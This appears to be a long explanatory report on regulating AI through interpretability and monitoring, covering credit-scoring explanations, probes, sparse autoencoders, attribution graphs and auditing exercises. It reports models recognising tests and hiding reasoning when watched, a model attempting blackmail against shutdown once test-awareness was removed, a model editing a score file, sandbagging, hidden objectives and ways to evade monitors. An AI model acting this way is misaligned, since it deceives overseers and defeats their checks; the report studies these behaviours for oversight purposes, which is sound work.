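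A company can't avoid the AI Act by moving its head office, because the Act covers any company that sells in the EU. It could still withhold a model from Europe or use it only internally. Kokotajlo worried that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and one country's law can't prevent that. For this reason, Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, wants the two governments to cooperate. Without such an agreement, a design rule for the most capable models would mainly restrain companies that need access to the regulated market.

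### Amodei's case for disclosure

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected a mandate for interpretability even though he wants the field to succeed quickly. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compared the field's eventual goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but he thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

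He argued that a law requiring companies to scan their models made no sense yet, because nobody could say what it should specify. He thought governments should instead make companies disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which of them behaved more responsibly.

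With this disclosure rule, regulators don't have to choose between naming an immature tool and writing something too vague to enforce. An official can check that a company has published the method it used and what it found without knowing which method is best. If a company used none, it has to say so. California's SB 53, passed five months later, has a similar structure. But disclosure only works if someone reacts to it. Amodei was relying on companies' concern for their reputations, and a bank that chooses a language model for its price may not care which developer has the better interpretability team. He also runs one of the companies that such a law would bind, so it's unsurprising that he preferred light rules, but his point about what a mandate would say doesn't depend on his motives.

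Some European duties already work this way for monitorability. The 2025 paper recommended that developers evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice has developers file this information with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. So a developer can have a duty to measure and report a decline in monitorability but no duty to prevent it.

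### Nanda's case for several imperfect checks

Amodei's essay suggests that the rules could eventually rest on interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks they shouldn't rest on it alone. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he answers the argument, popular in his field, that people need to look inside a model to find out what it is really doing because a deceptive model could fake good behaviour in any test.

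Nanda agrees that tests of behaviour have this problem, but he doubts that looking inside solves it. Current methods leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and deception could be in that part. Researchers usually have no independent record of what the network computes, so they can't easily tell a correct interpretation from a plausible but wrong one. It is also much harder to show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism than to find one. In December 2025 his team wrote, in a passage that Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents that reason at length in complex environments.

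He concludes that developers should combine interpretability with behavioural tests, monitoring and other safeguards, each of which may catch what the others miss. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous case in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same case only 8 times in 1,000 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all fail in the same situations, they miss 200 in 1,000, the same as one check alone.

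Some checks do appear to fail together. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that notices it is being observed in both situations could defeat both the test and the monitoring of its reasoning. A check on activations might be more independent, since a model may have less control over its activations than its words, but that needs testing too. Regulators should ask for evidence of how often the checks fail together, because a list of safeguards shows little about this.

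### Whether evidence rules let developers choose the standard

If the law demands only what can be checked with current tools, a company whose model can't be inspected with them may have to provide less evidence than its competitors. For example, if a rule required companies to monitor a model's written reasoning "where available", a developer could reduce what it had to monitor by moving the reasoning into activations. Galetti suggests that OpenAI may have had such a motive, but admits that he is speculating and offers no direct evidence. The rule would be badly designed even if every developer were honest, because it would still reward companies that chose opaque designs to cut costs.

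Competition makes the problem worse. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If the law defines good practice by what companies do, the least careful company can lower the standard for everybody.

Supporters of evidence rules can reasonably reply that the duty should attach to the use, not the tool. A developer would have to show, by any method, that overseers can detect certain kinds of misbehaviour at a stated rate, or else limit what the system may do. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Korbak made the related recommendation that developers measure monitorability and use the results in decisions about training and deployment. A law could also require that a new model score no worse than its predecessor unless the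 developer compensates with another check.

This reply brings evidence rules close to design rules, because a company that can't produce the evidence can't use the model for that purpose, whatever its architecture. The remaining disagreement is about timing. A design rule excludes a suspect architecture before anyone has shown that it does harm, while an evidence rule first gives the developer a chance to prove that it is harmless. Giving developers that chance is useful only if the tests are good enough to show when they are wrong.

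### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how much accuracy a lender should give up so that applicants it refuses can check its reasons. But Rudin's side, Amodei's side and the critics would all have to change their views if certain facts turned out differently.

- How much of a model's computation do current tools recover? If they recover enough to confirm the main reasons for a decision, an evidence rule can demand those reasons now, and the critics are wrong about such cases. If they recover little, a regulator who insists on true reasons has to insist on a simpler model.
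- Do the tools carry over from one architecture to another? If a new design makes them useless, developers can escape an evidence rule by changing the design, which is a strong argument for restricting designs. If researchers can adapt the tools in a few weeks, a ban on particular architectures is probably excessive.
- Does written reasoning remain informative? Korbak lists four threats to it: drift away from legible English, training that directly rewards certain-looking reasoning, indirect effects of other training, and a move to latent reasoning. A ban on loops deals only with the last of these, so it could leave regulators with text that is readable but no longer useful.
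- Does monitoring work at the scale of deployment? Thousands of agents can write millions of pages, which no human staff could read as they appear. Other AI models have to do most of the reading, and their missed cases and false alarms determine whether a duty to monitor achieves anything.
- Who has access? Companies often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) treats this as a decision about whether outside auditors can evaluate the model. If only the developer can see the full text and the activations, a regulator has to take the developer's word for the answers to the other four questions.

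## Scoring models and other predictors built on tabular data

Many models in lending, insurance, employment and health care work from tables, with one row per person and one column per fact, such as income or blood pressure. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites a European Banking Authority figure that 54 per cent of European banks used AI to assess credit by November 2024. Even so, most models that predict default are still traditional statistical ones, mainly because people can read them. Tabular data is therefore the best place to test Rudin's proposal, which depends on readable models predicting about as well as opaque ones.

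### Reading a model directly

Suppose the bank in the loan example replaces its neural network with a scorecard that adds points towards refusal. Debt payments above 40 per cent of income add 4 points, a missed payment adds 3, and less than two years in the same job adds 2. The bank refuses anyone with 6 points or more. The applicant has high debts and a new job, so she scores 6 and is refused. She can see from the scorecard that lower debt payments or more time in her job would have got her the loan.

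A short decision tree checks such facts in sequence. It might check her debts first, and her job only if her debts are high. The reasons for the decision are the results of the checks along her path through the tree.

Logistic regression, the method banks usually use, adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of repayment. Raising an input by one unit multiplies the odds by e^β, where β is the input's weight. If each percentage point of income spent on debt has a weight of 0.05, ten more points multiply the odds by about 1.65. The multiplier is the same for someone with almost no debt as for someone close to bankruptcy, which makes the model easy to interpret but often too simple.

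A generalised additive model replaces each weighted input with a curve:

log-odds of default = constant + f₁(debt) + f₂(time in job) + …

The bank can print every curve. A reader can see what the applicant's debt contributed by finding her debt on the horizontal axis and reading the curve's height there. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular version, learns the curves by fitting very small trees to one input at a time and cycling through the inputs, sometimes for thousands of rounds. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which appear as heatmaps.

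Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so the software keeps only the most important ones. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which applies EBMs to wind farms, proposes that experts then prune the model further, even though this can make it less accurate. A bump in a curve may be real or just noise in the data, and *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops ways to measure that uncertainty.

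### The accuracy of readable models

The opaque model most often used on tabular data is a set of boosted decision trees. The training software builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs. A person can read any one tree but can't follow the sum of hundreds, because each tree can mix several inputs.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Its main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The paper also tested the methods when a lender has few loans to learn from, using 9 of the datasets, and when defaults are rare, using 6.

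| Method | All 14 datasets | Only 750 loans | Only 0.25% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (tabular foundation model) | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.718 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.689 |

The best neural network trained only on the loan data scored 0.749, about the same as CatBoost. Logistic regression ranks about 35 fewer pairs in every 1,000 correctly than CatBoost, but it nearly matches CatBoost with only 750 loans and slightly beats it when defaults are very rare. A small lender therefore has little reason to prefer boosted trees, but a large one has more because better ranking saves money. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could reduce the capital a bank must hold by 12 to 17 per cent.

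The benchmark doesn't include generalised additive models, scorecards or single trees, so it leaves out the strongest readable competitors. Schwartz and colleagues tested two of these on data from Lending Club, a US online lender. They ranked the inputs with a post-hoc method, kept the top 10 of about 87, and trained an EBM and a logistic regression with added yes-or-no inputs from tiny trees. They report performance comparable to XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree model. They used only one dataset, but *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* also describes EBMs as comparable to the best boosting methods. Rudin's claim therefore looks plausible when the alternative is boosted trees. None of this work compares an EBM with TabPFN-3.

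Tabular foundation models also create new work for auditors. Developers first train them on a vast collection of tables, many of them artificial. A bank then gives the model a new application along with past loans and their outcomes, and the model makes a prediction without retraining. The decision depends on both the developer's weights and the past loans the bank chose to include. Baesens and colleagues want banks to validate the two separately and to check whether explanations stay the same when different loans are supplied.

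TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right. This matters little if the bank only ranks applicants, but it has to correct the predictions before using them to decide how much capital to hold.

### SHAP, LIME and one refusal

LIME and SHAP are the two most common post-hoc explanation methods in credit scoring. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation.

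SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the inputs one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when each input joins. For input j out of d inputs, the value is

φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

where S is a set of other inputs, |S| is its size, and f(S) is the score when the model knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, so the software usually takes shortcuts. A model also can't run with blank entries, so the software fills them in from other applicants' data, and the result depends on which applicants it uses.

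A refusal score might add 4 points if an applicant has both a short credit history and high utilisation (she uses most of the credit available to her), and 3 points if she has missed a payment. An applicant with all three factors would score 7.

The missed payment adds 3 points wherever it comes in the order, so its Shapley value is 3. The short history adds 4 points if it comes after high utilisation and nothing otherwise. It comes after high utilisation in half of the orders, so its value is 2. High utilisation also has a value of 2, by the same reasoning. The missed payment is therefore the main reason for her score.

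The factors can also be removed one at a time from the full application. Removing either the short history or the high utilisation lowers the score from 7 to 3. Removing the missed payment lowers it only to 4, so the missed payment is now the least important factor.

Both calculations are correct. SHAP divides the 4 joint points between two factors, while removal counts all 4 for each, so the three drops add up to 11. But if a legal notice gave only the main reason, that reason would depend on the method used.

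The choice could matter a great deal to the applicant. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with 4 points or more. She would still have 4 points and be refused if she cleared the missed payment, but would have 3 points and get the loan if she paid down her cards. SHAP would have directed her to the missed payment, the one factor that makes no difference on its own. US credit rules don't settle the choice, because the commentary to Regulation B accepts more than one method of selecting the principal reasons. With a score this simple, the bank could avoid the problem by printing the scoring rule.

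### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where one explanation counted a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another counted it as a reason not to.

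The researchers then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on two tables. One contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had scored, and the other contained twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on the German data, possibly because twenty inputs can be ordered in more ways than seven. They disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more.

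Users had no good way to settle these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen users pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of their answers, the users relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more often, with a setting that controls how strongly training favors agreement. A bank could then send more consistent notices. But the methods could still agree on a wrong answer, so a regulator shouldn't treat agreement as proof that an explanation is correct. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations, so a lender with a discriminatory model could try to make its explanations look harmless.

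### The impossibility theorems

When explanations disagree, at least some of them are unsuitable for a given purpose, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about methods that, like SHAP, are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, the attribution for an input depends only on that input's own function.

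People often use attributions to infer how a small change in an input would affect a model's output, for example whether more debt would raise an applicant's refusal score. The main theorem is that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, no inference from a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

To see why, suppose a model scores applicants only on their debt, and our applicant scores 60 when the average is 50. Because debt is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to be +10. The score might rise steadily with debt, or it might peak at a level of debt below hers and then fall. More debt would hurt her in the first case and help her in the second, but the attribution is +10 in both.

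The theorem has assumptions that limit where it applies:

- The input must be able to take many values. A yes-or-no factor, such as whether she missed a payment, falls outside the theorem.
- The comparison group must include people whose value for that input lies outside the small range in question. This is almost always true.
- The class of models must be flexible enough to bend freely away from the applicant. Ordinary neural networks are, but linear models aren't. If an analyst knew that the score was a straight line and that the applicant's debt was above average, she could deduce from the +10 that the score rises with debt.

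The proof also concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce the awkward models it uses. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, including one about credit approval. They checked whether attributions showed which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simpler methods that use only inputs close to the applicant's sometimes did much better, but not reliably. The experiments didn't include boosted trees, so they provide only indirect evidence about the opaque models that lenders use most.

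A simple alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten inputs for a noticeable effect, with no false alarms and a better than 90 per cent chance of finding one. A scoring model can do that many runs with little computing power. But the guarantee holds only if the output never changes too abruptly. A backdoor that responds to one exact loan sum violates this condition, so the method could easily miss it.

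### Monitoring a scoring model in use

A bank can log each decision of a scoring model as one row of inputs and a score, so monitoring takes little work. But the bank often learns only much later, or never, whether the score was right.

The bank can immediately check for input drift, a change in the kind of people who apply. Suppose 20 per cent of applicants had high utilisation when the bank trained its model and 35 per cent do now. A common measure of drift, the population stability index, multiplies each category's change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. In this example, the index is about 0.115. By a common rule of thumb, analysts investigate values above 0.1 and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25.

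Drift is only a warning sign. A model may still work well on new kinds of applicants, and it can also fail without any drift, for example if a recession makes the same kind of borrower twice as likely to default. To detect such a failure, the bank needs to know which borrowers defaulted. If it counts defaults within a year of the loan, it won't have full results for loans made in October 2026 until October 2027. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank supervisors recommended early-warning measures for models with long horizons. Missed first payments are an obvious measure to use.

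Some outcomes can't be observed, such as whether the people a bank refused would have repaid, or how the candidates an employer rejected would have done the job. In hospitals, a correct warning may lead a doctor to prevent the predicted event, and the records will then show a false alarm. Monitoring statistics that ignore these effects can be badly misleading even if every number in them is accurate.

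Errors in small groups also take a long time to detect. If a bank lends to 200 people in one district and expects 5 per cent of them to default, it expects 10 defaults. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 3 in either direction, so 15 defaults might be bad luck, even though that is 50 per cent more than the model predicted. The bank may need several years of loans to distinguish bad luck from a faulty model, and the average error across all its customers could look fine throughout that time.

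Supervisors mostly ask whether a company has a process for all this. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of financial market regulators, has published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. According to Mondaq's summary, supervisors may consider whether a firm has the knowledge and resources to test, maintain and monitor its systems. The toolkit warns that a system may perform poorly when live data differ from its training data, and that the people overseeing it may rely on it too much. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in December 2024 on updating AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can have the FDA approve a plan for specified future changes, including how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application.

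A company could also monitor its explanations. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes tracking measures that include how well SHAP and LIME agree over time. In its case study of a fraud detector that processed 50,000 transactions a day, accuracy stayed above 98 per cent, but by the time auditors arrived, 23 per cent of decisions had no explanation that met the chosen standard. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak because the figures are self-reported and inconsistent. The reported growth in that share, 0.8 percentage points a week, would have added about 42 points over the year.

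### How far auditors can answer the three questions

Auditors can test what any of these models does. But a bank has repayment records only for applicants it accepted, so estimating how many good borrowers it turns away involves some guesswork.

For a scorecard, a short tree or an additive model, the arithmetic behind each decision is fully visible. Choosing the "main" reason is still partly a matter of convention, as the example of the missed payment shows, but a regulator could settle it by prescribing a method. For boosted trees and neural networks, a bank can reliably say which changes would have reversed a decision. It has much less basis for ranking the reasons, and a regulator shouldn't accept a SHAP list as proof that the ranking is correct.

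Whether an auditor can rule out a hidden behaviour depends heavily on the type of model. A scorecard cannot contain a behaviour triggered by one exact loan amount. In an EBM, software can scan every stored value of the loan-amount curve for a spike. Boosted trees are harder to read, but their output changes only at the thresholds written into the trees. To single out one exact amount, they need a threshold just below it and another just above, and an auditor with the model file can list every loan-amount threshold in a few seconds. A trigger that combines several ordinary-looking inputs would be much harder to find, because the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

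A neural network has no such list to search. With a tabular foundation model, the fault could be in the supplier's weights or in the rows that the bank provides, so an auditor who finds no fault in one still has to check the other.

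## What tools can read inside transformer language models

An auditor can't search a transformer language model for suspicious thresholds either, so researchers who look inside one mostly study its activations, which a developer can copy while the model runs. The oldest tool for this, the probe, already helps protect a commercial product. Newer tools are meant to show much more, but there is less evidence that they work.

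### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to detect one property, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. To build one, a developer collects prompts that experts have labelled harmful or harmless, runs the language model on them, and records the activations at one of its middle layers. Each token produces a list of numbers there, often several thousand of them. Training then finds a weight for each position in the list, so that

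probability of harm = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −2 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. If the developer's threshold is lower than that, the system blocks the request or checks it more closely.

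This is the same logistic regression that banks use, but it is much harder to interpret because nobody can say what the 1,407th activation stands for.

A prompt has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. Averaging them can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a 30-token request for an attack, and the rest is harmless code. If the tokens in the request score 6 each and the others score −2, the average is still almost exactly −2, so the probe misses the attack.

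In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their averaging probe missed 99 per cent of the attacks in very long prompts. A better design takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. A variant that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

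The table compares the averaging probe and the ten-token probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to read each prompt and classify it.

| Error | Averaging probe | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
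| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

To rank the methods, Kramár and colleagues combined these errors into one figure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They write at one point that their best probe beats every language-model classifier, but in their results Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly lower combined error, 2.04 per cent against the probe's 2.50. The margins of error are wide, and a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini services.

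Probes work in practice, and a developer can report how often they fail on each kind of input. But a probe detects only the property its builder chose, and only as well as the labelled examples represent that property. Its performance can drop quickly when someone tries to evade it, as the disguised attacks show.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties to look for. It takes the activations x at one point in the model and rebuilds them as a sum of features:

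x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as x, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token, which is zero or more. There are usually several times as many features as activations. Training looks for the features that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Each direction is fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every f and doubling every d.

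Researchers hope that each token then activates only a few features, each with a meaning a person can recognise. They label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly, often with a language model's help. But the formula doesn't reward correct labels, and it encourages a problem called feature absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some text that fits its label. Suppose one feature responds to medicines and another to aspirin. On the word "aspirin", using the aspirin feature alone can score better under the formula, so the medicine feature stays at zero for one of the most common medicines. Someone who relied on the medicine label would miss this exception unless they tested for it.

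In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. Classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did worse than ordinary probes on the raw activations. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team made this line of research a lower priority but kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among others. The task suited probes, because the team knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples, so the result is limited evidence against sparse autoencoders. They should be most useful when an auditor has neither a known target nor labelled examples, and the auditing exercises described below test that.

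### Attribution graphs

Features show what the activations at one point represent, but not how the model gets from its input to its answer. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 to trace that path for a single prompt.

1. Researchers train a network of sparse features to imitate the model's neurons, so that it can stand in for them. Together with the rest of the original model, this is the replacement model.
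2. For the chosen prompt, they fix the attention pattern, meaning which earlier words each position draws on. They also add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the replacement model gives exactly the original output.
3. With these parts fixed, features influence each other in a simple way. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a feature promoting the word "Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature.
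4. They delete the weak connections, group similar features together and draw the remaining ones as a graph.
5. They change some of the features in the original model, to check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

In Anthropic's best-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it used the state to find the capital.

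Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs showed only part of the mechanism. Reading one graph took a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a loan file can run to thousands. The method couldn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, because step 2 takes the attention pattern as given. Anthropic later released software that lets outsiders trace open-weight models, then extended the method to cover attention in July 2025. These changes make the method more useful, but they don't show how often it now succeeds.

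### Words the model is close to writing

A newer tool gives up on the full path and asks which words a model's activations are pushing it towards. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced in July, calls it the Jacobian lens. The researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, for the current token and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer, J, and then calculate

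word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the list of activations under study, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activations into a score for each word. Norm is a standard rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The few words at the top of the resulting list are ones that these activations tend to make the model write at some point, even if it never writes them in this text. In roughly the first third of the layers, the word lists are mostly noise, and the basic method can only produce single tokens.

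Several of the examples come from Anthropic's pre-release tests, which it describes in documents called system cards. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received forged search results and left them out of its answer. The transcript doesn't show whether the model had overlooked them or recognised them as forged. At that point the lens produced "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which is evidence that the model had recognised them. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The edit was visible in the transcript, but the lens also produced "manipulation", which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

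A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 matters more for release decisions. It placed the model in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model never did so in 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation" from its activations. After that, the model mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The absence of blackmail in the first runs had therefore depended partly on the model detecting the test. Removing directions can disturb a model in other ways, so 13 in 180 isn't an estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in real use.

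Anthropic had already included a similar check in the September 2025 system card for Sonnet 4.5. In these cases, the internal evidence helped people interpret a behavioural test, but none shows that an internal reading alone decided a release. They are also selected examples. An auditor using the lens for screening would need to know how often "fake" or "manipulation" appears when a model is doing nothing wrong, such as helping someone write a crime novel.

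### Searching for planted flaws

Nobody knows which flaws a real model has, so researchers train a flaw into a model and test whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the automated graders used in its training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but a fourth that could only chat with the model did not. The exercise shows that access helps, but not how much looking at activations contributed. The Jacobian lens later gave "reward" and "bias" for this model even on prompts such as a multiplication problem, but gave neither word for a comparison model without the flaw.

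In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to one country's interests, in versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, since ten accusations, most of them false, would not help a regulator much in a real audit.

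The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 per cent. It uses a second AI model to write many fragments of text, which the suspect model continues outside the chat format. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. One white-box tool, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, made the agent worse overall because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

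Sparse autoencoders helped little on average but a great deal in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user mentioned a specific law. On one of these models, the auditing agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, in 8 when it also had the autoencoder, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. On another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might well have followed the clue, so the results partly reflect the agent's ability.

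How well a tool finds a flaw in a model depends partly on how the flaw got there. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that a tool's success varies enormously with the method used to train the flaw in. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that measures of a flawed model's realism correlate with how easily auditors can examine it, though it doesn't show causation. Training on a narrow set of examples seems to leave unusually clear traces, so planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

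In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code, and the mistake nearly disappeared when the researchers renamed two variables called "max" and "min". An AI agent had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change such a behaviour. It read the transcript, and in some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools' output usually included both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The output of one of the newer tools included a cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

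Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent change the prompt or the activations, because it could then have found the answer by experiment. An auditor with access to the model can make the edit, run the model 30 times and count the results. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, cost one or two dollars.

The least encouraging exercise tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 hours, the auditors had correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging. Probes for deception had correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to harmless quirks that the opposing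 team had trained into the models, and the auditors couldn't tell which flags to trust.

In a second round, the auditors could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Training on one correct answer restored both sandbaggers' full abilities, but it sometimes improved innocent models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities, without trying to detect it. The opposing team was trying hard to win, and five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the exercise does show that skilled people with white-box access can do worse than chance.

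### Detecting an error and correcting it

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an overseer could correct a model's answer by adjusting its activations when a probe detects that the model is about to make a mistake. The test used 400 patient cases, of which 144 were dangerous. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, recognised the danger in 65 of the 144. A probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.98, so it almost always ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one.

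They then tried to use this information to correct the model's answers. They calculated the average difference between its activations in the cases it had caught and those it had missed, and added that difference while the model wrote its answer. At normal strength, this corrected five errors but made five right answers wrong. At ten times the strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases and made 4 of the 65 correct ones wrong. They also found 3,695 sparse-autoencoder features associated with danger, but raising the top 20 changed no answers. In a different model, built around medical concepts that people can adjust, changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones.

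A probe can succeed where these interventions fail because it only has to find a pattern that correlates with danger. The model may not use that pattern when it generates text, and later layers may undo a change made at one layer.

The experiment probably exaggerates the gap, for several reasons:

- The software that graded the answers overlooked some genuine warnings. With better grading, the model recognised 73 per cent of the dangers, not 45.
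- Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points, but they get it by subtracting the share of dangers the model caught from the probe's AUC, which is a different kind of measure.
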